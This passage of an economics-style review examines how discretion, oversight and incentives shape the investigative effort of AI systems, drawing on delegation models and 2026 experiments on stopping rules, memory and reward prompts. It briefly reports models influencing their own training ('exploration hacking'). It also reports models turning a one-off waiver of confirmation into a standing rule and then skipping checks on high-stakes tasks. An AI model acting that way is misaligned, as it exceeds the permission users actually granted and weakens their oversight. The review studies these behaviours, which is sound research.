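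The principal may even prefer an AI that sometimes recommends a project other than her favourite. Suppose b is 0.6, E is 0.3, and the human has authority. If the AI always recommends her favourite project, his effort is 0.49 and she gets 0.595. Now suppose that in half the cases where it knows the payoffs, the AI instead recommends a project worth 0.8 to her and only 0.1 of b to him. He then has more reason to find something better himself, so his effort rises to 0.54 and her payoff to 0.608. With no AI, she would get 0.54.

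Athey and colleagues call this an antagonistic AI. Like the gap in Ball and Gao's permitted decisions, its bias makes ignorance less comfortable, but it is the human working with the AI who learns more. An "unreliable" AI, by contrast, has authority, but the principal keeps it below its technical best so that the human stays alert. When the principal benefits from a better AI, they call it a replacement if it has authority and an augmentation if the human does. They suggest that a firm might train these types differently. For instance, a replacement AI may need data from repeated experiments, while an antagonistic AI would need data on the outcomes people dislike. Plans about who will have authority can therefore affect what an AI learns, but only through whoever plans its training.

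### Whether people investigate less beside an AI

Experiments have found that people put in less effort when the AI is better, but the size of the drop varies widely. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) models the conflict between AI quality and human effort, and reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters were hired to review 44 résumés. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) puts the loss of effort in that experiment at nearly 40% when the AI's assessments were more precise. In the 2025 paper's own experiment, effort fell by about a tenth.

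In one experiment, participants judged whether factual statements were true and were paid according to their performance. Some of the time, they could see GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. Seeing it reduced the share of statements for which they consulted outside sources from about 69% to 63%, the share for which they clicked a Google link from 42% to 37%, and the time they spent on each statement from 48 seconds to 45. They saved about seven seconds when the AI was confident that a statement was true, but only one when it was unsure. This fits Athey and colleagues' account, since participants cut back most when their own work was least likely to matter.

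Accuracy nevertheless rose, from about 69% to 73%, because the AI's information improved it more than the lost effort reduced it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore found no reason to hide or blur the AI's assessments. Their participants seem to have been in the range where effort responds too weakly for a worse AI to help. But the experiment varied only what people saw and which statements the AI classified without them. Because people did not investigate the same statement with and without the final say, the experiment can't show how much effort authority itself adds.

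The balance between human and AI authority has moved quickly. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often different arrangements would reach the right answer:

| Who decides | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People who see the AI's assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of statements between them | 75.7% | 86.7% |

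Giving people the final say on everything was slightly better than giving it to the AI when the AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Giving people the final say is more than three points worse when the AI is GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. The best arrangement still sends 13.9% of statements to people, but they add almost nothing. These estimates assume that people respond to a given level of confidence from Sol as they did to the same level from GPT-4o.

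Participants in the fact-checking experiment lost more accuracy by trusting their own judgement too much than by making less effort. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points. The drop in effort reduced the accuracy of their independent judgements by only about 0.1 points on average, although the loss was 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated false with high confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a related problem among professional radiologists. AI predictions didn't improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as unrelated to what they already knew. An employer therefore can't infer from poor results alone that a person working with an AI has stopped trying.

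People also respond to the stakes. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers, and they were more willing to suspend judgement. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a formula that accounts for some of this. A person who trusts the AI accepts its answer unless her own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than a certain threshold. That threshold is the effort of solving the problem divided by the sum of the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort is 0.2 and the reward and penalty are both 1, the threshold is 10 percentage points, so someone who would be right 85% of the time will accept the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the reward and penalty rise to 5 each, the threshold falls to 2 points and she will solve the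 problem herself.

She is not being careless in the first case, but her employer may still wish she had done the work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) likewise models a rational worker who, from the employer's point of view, hands too much to the AI and checks too little of its work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that a firm wants at least as much human effort on each project as the worker volunteers, even if both accurately understand what the AI can do. One reason is that the firm pays to run the AI, so it still benefits from human work past the point where the worker would rather stop.

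In research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon find that paying people to stay alert becomes expensive as AI improves. Suppose the effort of checking an answer is worth $1 to the worker, and the employer pays only for errors found. The bonus per error must then be at least $10 if one answer in ten is wrong, and at least $1,000 if one in a thousand is wrong.

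*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Athey and colleagues and argues that when organisations need information that people would gather, they may do well to leave decisions to those people or to invest less in AI reliability. It relates this to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. The fact-checking results give reason to doubt that less reliable AI would often be worthwhile. But those results concern effort on one statement at a time, and people who stop investigating for years might also lose the ability to do it.

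### The developer as the agent

The assumptions of the original delegation models fit a developer much better than the AI it trains. The developer chooses how much to spend on training, bears the cost and can try to predict how customers or regulators will let people use the system. It may invest in reliability because it expects them to give its systems more authority. It remains unclear whether the authority itself provides the incentive.

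In the executive example, the AI system now shares α = 0.9 of her interests, and its developer can charge her whatever extra competence is worth to her. If she keeps authority and has a 0.5 chance of knowing the answer herself, a small increase in the system's competence, e, is worth 0.45 times that increase. If she delegates but keeps investigating, it is worth only 0.40 times the increase, because a more competent system will more often choose its own favourite when she knows a better site. If she delegates and stops investigating, it is worth 0.90 times the increase. A developer whose cost is e²/2 per customer would therefore set e at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.90 in the three cases.

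Formal authority alone therefore makes the developer invest slightly less in this example. The large increase in investment comes from the customer no longer checking, and it would be just as large if she kept the right to decide but approved everything. Expecting less supervision can motivate the developer to invest more because its product then has to supply knowledge that the customer used to supply.

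A developer may also benefit directly from what the system decides. Suppose an agentic system buys parts for factories and its developer earns a commission from some suppliers. Like Aghion and Tirole's manager, the developer then has a favourite choice and a private benefit b. With the original numbers, giving the system authority raises the developer's investment and the customer's payoff by as much as it raised the manager's effort and the executive's payoff. Discretion motivates learning here, but the customer gets a more competent system by letting the developer steer some of her purchases.

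One customer can hardly affect a developer's investment in either case, because the developer sells the same model to many others. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, divide the cost of training by the number of places where a firm uses the system. A training run that costs $100 million adds $10,000 to the cost of each of 10,000 deployments, but only $100 to each of a million. Investment should depend on how many customers the developer expects to relax their supervision, so a change in regulation or insurance could have an effect that a single customer's settings could not.

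If this version is right, investment should start to rise when developers expect wider permission, which may be well before customers grant it. More of the investment should also go into abilities that make up for reduced supervision, such as noticing mistakes and recognising when to ask for help. A general rise in capability would be weak evidence for this version, because competition for supervised uses can also produce one. The developer also has to believe that the permission will last. Like the official in Gailmard and Patty's model, it might believe this without a promise if it expects regulators to find a capable system more useful with more discretion.

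Some formal models already contain parts of this argument. Banerjee and Singh's model includes a contest in which people improve their skills while the AI side invests in capability and reliability. However, the AI is rewarded by being chosen for a task on grounds of cost and risk, and its freedom in carrying out the task doesn't vary.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) comes closer. In its model, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an AI and what to charge for it. A user decides whether to buy it and then makes a hidden effort to judge what is at stake. In one example, the AI predicts whether a patient has cancer, and the doctor works out whether intensive treatment would benefit that patient. A wrong decision may harm a third party, and the law divides liability between the manufacturer and the user.

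If the user knows how accurate the AI is, she should bear all the liability. She will pay less for an AI that exposes her to more damages, so its price already gives the manufacturer the right incentive to invest. If she overestimates its accuracy, the manufacturer can profit from her mistake by investing too little or, in some cases, too much, and she puts too little effort into her own judgement. Making the manufacturer share the liability can then improve its investment and, under some conditions, her effort.

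In this model, the developer's investment in competence responds to the rules under which people use its product. But only the liability rule changes, and the user always makes the decision. Obidzinski and Oytana deliberately exclude algorithms that gather information, decide and act by themselves. To represent the developer's response to discretion, their model would have to let a customer or regulator choose how much the AI may do unsupervised, and specify whether that choice comes before the investment or depends on its results. User overconfidence would probably become a worse problem, because a customer who has stopped checking has fewer chances to discover her mistake.

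### How training could respond to discretion after all

A model with fixed weights can still behave differently depending on its input. Suppose a developer trains a model on tasks in which searching raises its chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9. A correct answer scores 1 point, and searching deducts 0.1. If the model's answer is final, searching raises its expected score by 0.3. In other tasks, a simulated supervisor supplies the correct answer nine times out of ten whatever the model does. Searching then adds 0.04 before the deduction, so it lowers the expected score by 0.06 overall. If the input shows which kind of task it is, reinforcement learning will tend to strengthen searching in the first kind and weaken it in the second.

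If a customer later tells this model that nobody will review its work, it may search more. To an observer, it would resemble the division manager, who puts in more effort when his superior is less likely to settle the matter. Training produced this response with a score and a penalty in place of the manager's private benefit and burden, so the model need not care about the outcome at run time. The developer can still have fixed the model's competence, because the model may use the same competence to investigate more in one situation than in another.

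But the developer also chose the scoring. Removing the penalty for searching could have produced a model that investigates thoroughly in both situations, and penalising searches in unreviewed tasks could have produced one that investigates less when it has more freedom. Two equally capable models might therefore respond to discretion in opposite ways. The theory derives an official's or manager's response from interests that the principal has to take as given, whereas a developer can change a model's response directly.

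A further objection is that a model might influence what training teaches it, in which case its competence would be partly its own choice. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) consider this possibility in *Exploration Hacking*.

When an AI system helps to develop its successor, its discretion could affect the competence that the successor acquires in training, even if the successor has no discretion of its own. Suppose a laboratory lets an AI system choose the training data for the next model without approval. If this discretion makes the system investigate the data more carefully, it will affect what the next model knows. The laboratory's human researchers might meanwhile investigate less, as Athey and colleagues would predict.

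## Models of how much an AI system investigates during a task

Training may fix what a system can do, but on each task the system still has to stop investigating at some point and act. Economists and statisticians call this a stopping problem. They define the value of information as the average improvement that the next finding would make to the decision. The usual rule is to keep investigating while that value exceeds the value of the resources needed to obtain the finding.

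*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives the example of a search through legal documents. An analyst's time costs £5 per document, and finding a relevant one saves £200 in litigation costs. Reading another document is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 2.5% chance of being relevant.

The same rule works for a language model when each tool call uses resources, but *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) points out that a system that looks only one step ahead would stop too early if a repair depends on two files and neither is useful without the other. Opening one file gains nothing, although opening both may be well worth the resources.

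An AI system might also ask for help too early. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a system that can continue by itself or pass the problem to someone else. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 30 and the system has a 0.8 chance of being right. Passing the problem on carries a loss of 3 but raises the chance of a right answer to 0.95. The expected loss is 6 if the system answers now and 4.5 if it passes the problem on. But a further check might carry a loss of 1 and show whether the system's answer is right. The system could then keep a right answer and pass the problem on only if its answer was wrong, for an expected loss of 1.9.

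### Where discretion enters

Suppose an agentic system has written a repair and could run one more test before submitting it. The test costs $2 and has a 0.2 chance of catching an error that would cost $30. If the system's action is final, the test is worth $6, so the system should run it. If a reviewer will check the repair afterwards and catch 80% of such errors, the test matters only for the other 20%. It is then worth $1.20, so the system should skip it.

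If p is the chance that the test catches an error, L the loss from that error, c the cost of the test and r the share of such errors that the reviewer would catch, the system should run the test when

(1 − r)pL > c.

With these numbers, the system should run the test with or without a reviewer whenever r, the share of errors she catches, is below two thirds. If she catches half the errors, for example, the test is still worth 3. Giving the system the final say therefore changes whether it runs the test only if the reviewer catches enough errors to make the test redundant.

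All these costs and benefits are the customer's. She pays for the tokens the test uses, and she suffers if the error gets through. If training or instructions have made the system weigh her costs and benefits correctly, it will run the test when its action is final and skip it when a good reviewer comes next, as she would want. The division manager worked harder when he had authority because he could get a private benefit. The system has no such motivation problem for discretion to solve, and it runs the test when its action is final because nobody else will catch the error.

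Ending the routine review still saves the customer money if the reviewer's time costs more than 0.8 per repair and this is the only kind of error that matters, because keeping her costs 1.2 in missed errors plus her time, and relying on the test costs 2. However, the test may be a poor substitute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that reducing supervision moves verification to other people and other times, and that the system that acted may also produce the evidence that its action was right. A system that has misunderstood the task may write a test that contains the same misunderstanding.

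The calculation changes if someone other than the customer pays for the test. Suppose a contractor runs the system for a fixed fee per repair, pays for its tokens, and refunds a tenth of any loss. The test is worth only 0.6 to the contractor even when nobody reviews the repair, so the contractor will set the system to skip it. This is moral hazard, in which an agent does too little of a hidden and costly action because others receive much of the benefit. The contractor would have to bear more than a third of the loss for the test to be worth running. With the reviewer in place, even bearing the whole loss wouldn't be enough. The agent therefore needs both a large enough stake in the outcome and enough discretion that nobody will redo its work.

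### Paying a share of the result

The contractor's stake is the subject of a model by Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. Their agent chooses which language model to use on a task and how many tokens to spend. The principal sees the quality of the result but neither of those choices, and she pays the agent a share, α, of what the result is worth. Quality is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and it depends on the number of tokens, x:

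q = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

M is the best accuracy the model can reach, and k is how quickly it gets there. Each token adds less than the one before. The agent pays c per token, measured in the same units as quality, so it stops when the next token's contribution to its own pay, αMke^(−kx), has fallen to c. That happens at

x* = (1/k) ln(αMk/c).

The agent starts work only when the share α exceeds an activation threshold, τ = c/(Mk), because below that threshold even the first token isn't worth using.

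Take M = 80, k = 0.001 and c = 0.02, which makes τ equal to 0.25:

| Agent's share (α) | Tokens | Quality | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 470 | 30 | 2.6 | 18.0 |
| 0.50 | 693 | 40 | 6.1 | 20.0 |
| 0.75 | 1,099 | 53 | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| 1.00 | 1,386 | 60 | 32.3 | 0 |

Giving the agent a larger share raises quality but leaves the principal less of it. Sreenivas and Larson show that the best share for her to give is √τ, which here is 0.5. Together, the two parties then get 26.1, compared with 32.3 if the agent kept everything. In theory, the principal could let the agent keep everything and charge it 32.3 in advance, but most agents could not or would not pay for the right to do a job.

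The agent's hidden choice of model can also hurt the principal. Suppose the agent could also use a cheaper model with M = 40, k = 0.002 and c = 0.008. This model has an activation threshold of 0.1, and the agent prefers it until the agent's share reaches about 0.75. If the principal offers a share of 0.5, she now gets the cheaper model and a payoff of 16. Her best option is to offer about 0.32, which still gets her the cheaper model but raises her payoff to 18.7. She is therefore worse off than if the cheaper model didn't exist. But if the more capable model also has the lower threshold, the agent never uses the other one, even if its price per token is lower.

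Sreenivas and Larson measured how accuracy rose with tokens for six small open models on mathematics problems and a broad multiple-choice exam, and these curves fit the results closely. On the mathematics problems, the smaller of two Llama models levelled off at 50% accuracy and the larger at 82%. Two DeepSeek reasoning models needed about 1,000 tokens before they produced any right answers. The agent has to recover the cost of this "burn-in" too. In the example above, a burn-in of 300 tokens would cost the agent 6, nearly all of what it earns at a share of 0.5.

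They then had a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and estimates the reward from each, play the agent. After 2,000 rounds with randomly chosen shares, it had learned to switch from the smaller Llama to the larger at a share of 0.41, compared with the theory's prediction of 0.37. Its other switching points on mathematics were also within about 12% of the predictions. A second algorithm played the principal for 3,000 rounds and settled near the best share. The results show that simple learners can find the theoretical solution. They don't show that markets produce it, because the researchers chose most of the token prices so that a switch would occur.

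The algorithm did the optimising in these simulations, while the language models only answered questions, using prompts that did not mention the share. In a market, the agent would be a firm that sells a service such as contract review and decides which model to run and for how long. Sreenivas and Larson also tried three larger language models in the algorithm's place, giving them instructions to maximise profit and a log of their last 20 decisions. These models chose the more capable option more often as the share rose, but all three bought fewer tokens than they should have, and their spending levelled off once the share was high enough to justify the better model.

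The incentive in this model is money rather than discretion. The agent always chooses the model and the number of tokens, and the principal never replaces its answer with her own. If she did so half the time and paid only for answers she used, an offered share of 0.5 would be worth 0.25 to the agent, and it would spend nothing. But if she paid for measured quality whether or not she used the answer, the agent would work just as hard even if it had no say in the decision. Paying for quality requires someone to measure it, and Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed cost of checking doesn't change the best share. The arrangement stops being worthwhile only if that cost exceeds M(1 − √τ)², which is 20 in the example.

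### Teaching a model when to stop

Someone sets a token budget before the work begins, but it would be better for the system to stop when it has found what it needs. Several groups have tried to train models to do this.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained a small model to decide when to stop asking questions in a medical interview. They started from conversations between a simulated doctor and patient. After each answer from the patient, a separate model tried 50 times to diagnose the patient from the conversation so far. The researchers looked for an answer that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled the conversation up to that answer "terminate". They then replaced the doctor's last question with different ones until the success rate was below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue". Since the two versions differed only in the last exchange,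 the model couldn't tell them apart by their length. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the training set had 4,780 examples.

A model trained on ordinary conversations, without these pairs, became more likely to stop as the interview got longer, whatever the patient had revealed. A model trained on the pairs tended to stop just after the decisive answer. The original model could tell whether a conversation contained enough information 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the pairs raised that to 85%. Adding the written explanations lowered it to 66%, although the model then stopped less erratically and did better overall. On dermatology cases unlike those in training, this model still beat a rule of asking a fixed number of questions, which the original model and the one trained on ordinary conversations did not.

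The 50-point rise and the 30% ceiling used in the labels measure only whether the diagnosis is likely to be right, not the burden of asking a question or the harm from a wrong diagnosis. So this training does not teach the model to ask more questions when its diagnosis is final than when a doctor will check it, although it should ask more under the stopping rule.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) does include a penalty for investigating. In its simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can pick a box immediately or check one first, which multiplies the eventual prize by a number γ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to pick the most likely box if its probability is above γ and otherwise to check it. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model should pick immediately when γ is 0.5 but check when γ is 0.9. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed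 the best policy 94% of the time when it had the probabilities and could reason before answering. It did so 23% of the time without the probabilities, and 20% of the time with the probabilities but no reasoning.

The probabilities are rarely known in real tasks, so Ding and colleagues estimated them. In one task, a model answered factual questions and could look up a document first. A model with a 0.3 chance of knowing the answer and a 0.6 chance after a search should search only if γ is at least 0.5. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was a very inaccurate estimate of how often it knew the answer, so the researchers corrected it using past results and put the corrected figure in the prompt. The model's average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. Always searching would have given an average reward of 0.213, and never searching 0.226.

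In a third task, the model had to write code to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the file's name. It could test its guesses first or run the code immediately, and the relative penalties for the two varied. Reinforcement learning on the final reward taught it to test first every time, whatever the penalties. When the prompt also included estimated probabilities for each format, the trained model adjusted to the penalties, and its reward rose slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268. Plain reinforcement learning could fail in a similar way when a model is given discretion. A developer could reward the model for searching more when nobody will review its answer, and it might still learn to search the same amount whether or not there is a review.

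AI models can keep searching even after judging the results useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agentic systems a search tool and then made it return irrelevant text. The models whose judgements they recorded rated these results useless 97–100% of the time, but most of them kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped searching and gave an answer on only one of 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

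Telling the models more changed when they stopped, but mostly did not make them stop based on the evidence. With a stated budget of eight actions, the smaller models answered on the eighth, and with a budget of 16 they answered on the sixteenth. They still answered at the deadline when each search had a price. Stopping reliably followed the evidence only when the software around the model responded to five useless results by removing every option except answering. Most of the models tested were small. Claude Sonnet 5 did partly base its stopping on the evidence without this restriction, but it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the software would have forced an answer.

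Training can do better than this in some settings. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on a task where each inspection of a candidate has a cost. Both versions soon found the same best candidate, worth 93.29. The version from before reinforcement learning still inspected all 14 candidates, spent 134 and finished with a loss. The trained version stopped after eight inspections, having spent 27. This is only one pair of runs, but it shows a model weighing what another inspection might gain against its cost.

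### Whose choice a trained stopping rule is

On a particular task, the system with a trained stopping rule chooses how much to learn. The medical model might stop after four questions with one patient and eleven with another, without the developer having picked either number. Predicting when it will stop requires knowing what the patients said. But Liu and colleagues decided how sure of a diagnosis the model should be before stopping, and a higher threshold would have made the model more thorough.

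An official, like an AI system, doesn't choose everything that makes her thorough, but her superior has to work with her as she is. With an AI system, the developer can change the rule for when it stops investigating, the customer can raise the effort setting, and whoever writes the surrounding software can force the system to stop or continue. For analyzing incentives, a trained stopping rule is therefore better understood as the developer's choice, with adjustments by the customer.

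These controls are limited because a customer can buy more tokens without knowing whether the system will use them on the right files. Zhang and colleagues also found that models, at best, only partly followed a stopping rule in the prompt. An agent that cared about the outcome would look for the right files without being told.

### What a system keeps between tasks

Knowledge that an AI system can keep from one task to the next is its closest equivalent to what Gailmard and Patty call relationship-specific expertise. For the system, as for their officials, studying something may be worth the effort over several tasks even if it isn't for one, provided the system still has the results.

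Coding systems now routinely keep such results. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding tool Claude Code starts every conversation by loading both the instruction files the user has written and "auto memory", the notes Claude writes for itself. The Decoder's *Claude Code now remembers your fixes, your preferences, and your project quirks* reports that the automatic notes are on by default and that users can turn them off. For systems that run on its own servers, Anthropic has added a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and selects memories to store (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that completion rates rose about sixfold with this feature in tests by Harvey, a legal software company. That figure comes from a customer's own tests and appeared in a product announcement, so it is weak evidence about other uses.

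In these products, the system chooses much of what goes into the notes, but the notes don't belong to it the way an official's expertise belongs to her. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says developers can export the memory files and control what the system retains. A firm could give the notes to a competing model, or keep them after replacing the system that wrote them. The firm doesn't have to promise the system future discretion to motivate it to learn about the firm.

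Researchers have given some systems more control over their own learning. *SkillMaster* (2026) lets the model doing a task also decide whether to keep, propose or update a skill, which is a file of instructions for a type of task. In the earlier designs it describes, a teacher model or a fixed procedure decides what to store. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), the system sets itself practice tasks, aiming for ones that it fails at first but can learn to do, and stores the lessons in memory. Most other work on self-set practice uses the tasks to update the model's weights. Setting oneself exercises looks much like an official studying her policy area, but the system's reason to practise came from the researchers, not from any prospect of future authority.

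Systems vary in how well they judge what will be useful to them. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial systems to write skill files for a task and then do the task with only those files. The systems scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skill files at all, while files written by human experts raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes the system never opened the files it had written. In other cases, writing them took effort away from the task, or the files contained confidently stated errors. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports, in contrast, that skills written by models often did better than handcrafted ones. In that experiment, the researchers put the skill directly into the prompt, so the model did not have to find it. Li and colleagues also had the systems write their files before attempting the task,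 which is more like preparing for a job from general knowledge than learning by doing it.

A different problem arises when a model's notes go beyond what the experience behind them supports. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark that suggested anxiety or trouble with numbers or forms, and five models recorded it in between 78% and 100% of their notes. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied remarks about discretion itself. During a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, the user told the model to stop asking for confirmation. Across five models, 69–94% of the notes written after the chore stated a standing rule for future sessions.

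The researchers then gave the model its note and a simulated task with much higher stakes. In some of these tasks, it could have discovered a serious problem by running an optional check, without interrupting the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always ran the check when it had no note, but with a note it acted without checking in 66% of the coding tasks.

The models with notes had more freedom to act but investigated less. Under the stopping rule, they should have investigated more, because a check beforehand should be worth more when nobody will be asked to confirm the action. The most likely explanation is that the models took the permission as a sign that the user wanted speed. When the user had asked for speed and said nothing about confirmation, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check even more often, in 72% of the coding tasks. A customer who wants a system to use its discretion carefully may therefore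 have to ask for checks as well as waive confirmations.

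## Experiments that offer language models rewards for effort

In the delegation models, discretion motivates the division manager and the civil service zealots only because they want a particular outcome. An experimenter can therefore test part of the mechanism without changing a language model's discretion, by offering it something it appears to want and measuring whether it works harder.

Researchers ran several tests in 2026 that offered language models rewards for effort, all by adding text to a prompt. A sentence promising $1,000 does not change the model's weights the way a score in reinforcement learning does, and nobody pays the money.

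### Preferred outcomes and the quality of writing

When researchers ask a language model to choose between pairs of outcomes, its choices are usually consistent enough to form a ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed this for seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes included saving some number of people in a given country, saving animals of a given species, and passing a given policy. For each model, they fitted scores for the outcomes to some of its choices. These scores predicted the choices left out of the fitting with 94% accuracy on average.

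Each model then wrote competition entries, which were persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the entry won. The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

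Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the panel would notice. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the entry written under the condition named first, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Essays | Grants | Incidents | Translations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
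| Request for effort against no request | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

If a model worked harder for outcomes it preferred, it would win clearly more than half of the comparisons in the top row. None of the seven models did so reliably on any task, and the panel called more than half of the 8,400 pairs a tie. The margin of error on the overall figure runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but it would be far smaller than the effect of asking for more effort.

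If the models' preferences were too weak to have an effect, the win rate should rise with the gap between the two scores, but overall it did not. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps did have the highest win rate, 57.3%. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers' forum post about the study, attributes this to the policy outcomes, where models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low rather than better for ones they ranked high. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. Most of these tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off, but switching it on for the essays made no difference.

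Other researchers have found a similar gap with different methods. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They measured each model's preferences among 72 entities a user might donate to. When a user asked where to donate, all five models' recommendations closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less.

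The researchers then told the models that right answers to reading questions would earn money for one of these entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences had no detectable effect on any model's performance. Of all these tests, the longer tasks most resemble the work of an agentic system. However, Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum throughout, which may have left them little chance to respond to the incentive.

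*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related gap in games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when researchers measured their preferences directly than when the models had to choose a strategy.

In the original delegation models, the manager's private benefit, b, determines both which warehouse site he picks and how hard he studies the sites. In Slama and colleagues' results, a language model's preference strongly affects what it recommends but hardly affects how well it works. A principal who delegated to such a system would face the same bias as with any agent who disagrees with her, but would get little or none of the extra learning that was supposed to make up for it.

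### Asking for effort

The request that won 76.8% of comparisons was only a few sentences long, with instructions not to write a "merely adequate" piece and to use as much care and effort as possible. Both prompts in this comparison offered the same good cause, funding for a children's hospital, so only the request differed. The request reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

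The figure may somewhat overstate the improvement. The request made essays 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer, and the panel tended to favor longer texts. In translation, which leaves less room to add material, the win rate was only 61.8%. But another model, which scored the texts on specific qualities, also rated the essays higher for depth of argument and the incident reports higher for concrete recommendations. Offering a high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one lengthened essays by 0.3 words and incident reports by 1.6, and did not measurably change any of these qualities.

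Asking a model for more effort does not always help. Before settling on writing tasks, Zhou and Ackerman tried a strong appeal for effort on three standard tests: GPQA (difficult science questions), the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench (programming). Scores did not improve, and they concluded that models already do their best on such problems by default. An essay, by contrast, has no single right answer, and a model may stop at an adequate draft unless asked for more.

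If an AI system is more thorough when asked, there is less reason to give up control to it. In the warehouse example, delegating raised the manager's chance of learning the payoffs from 0.40 to 0.56, and the executive's payoff to 0.724. Suppose she uses an AI system instead, and asking it to be thorough raises its chance of learning the payoffs from 0.40 to 0.56 too. She can then keep the right to decide, which gives her 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56 × 0.9 = 0.752. Asking the manager would have achieved little, because she could not see his effort and he bore the burden of it.

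This example assumes that a request makes a system find out more as well as write better. The models had nothing to look up in Zhou and Ackerman's tasks, so the results cannot show whether a request makes a system find out more.

### Promises of money

Economists have standard tasks for measuring how hard people work, such as counting the zeros in a table or decoding strings of letters. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave eight of them to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model tried each task 20 times under each of five prompts. One prompt didn't mention pay, one said there would be none, and one promised $0.50 for every correct answer. The other two repeated the no-pay and $0.50 conditions and also told the model that it was a human participant.

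The promise of pay had no detectable effect. Accuracy was 68.5% when the prompt didn't mention pay, 68.1% when it ruled pay out and 68.6% when it promised pay. The half-point difference between the last two is about 18 of the 3,680 answers per prompt. Both human versions also scored 68.6%. Several p-values in the regression tables are greater than 1, which is impossible, so the raw accuracies are better evidence.

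However, the design left little room for effort to vary. Where a model had an adjustable effort setting, the researchers set it to "high" for every prompt. They also limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and counted anything longer as wrong. On four of the eight tasks, average accuracy was at least 90% with no mention of pay. The models had plenty of room to improve on Sudoku, where they solved 25% of puzzles, and on counting zeros, where their accuracy was 27%. But a model that reasoned for longer in response to the money would have risked exceeding the limit and having its answer marked wrong.

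Belotti and colleagues explain their result by arguing that language models have "no effort margin to adjust", since the wording of a prompt does not alter the procedure that produces the answer. This is true of each token, because a given model does roughly the same kind of computation whatever reward the prompt offers. But the wording can change how many tokens the model produces and what it does with them, as Zhou and Ackerman's longer incident reports show. The models' failure to respond to money in this experiment therefore needs another explanation, or a test in which they are free to use more tokens.

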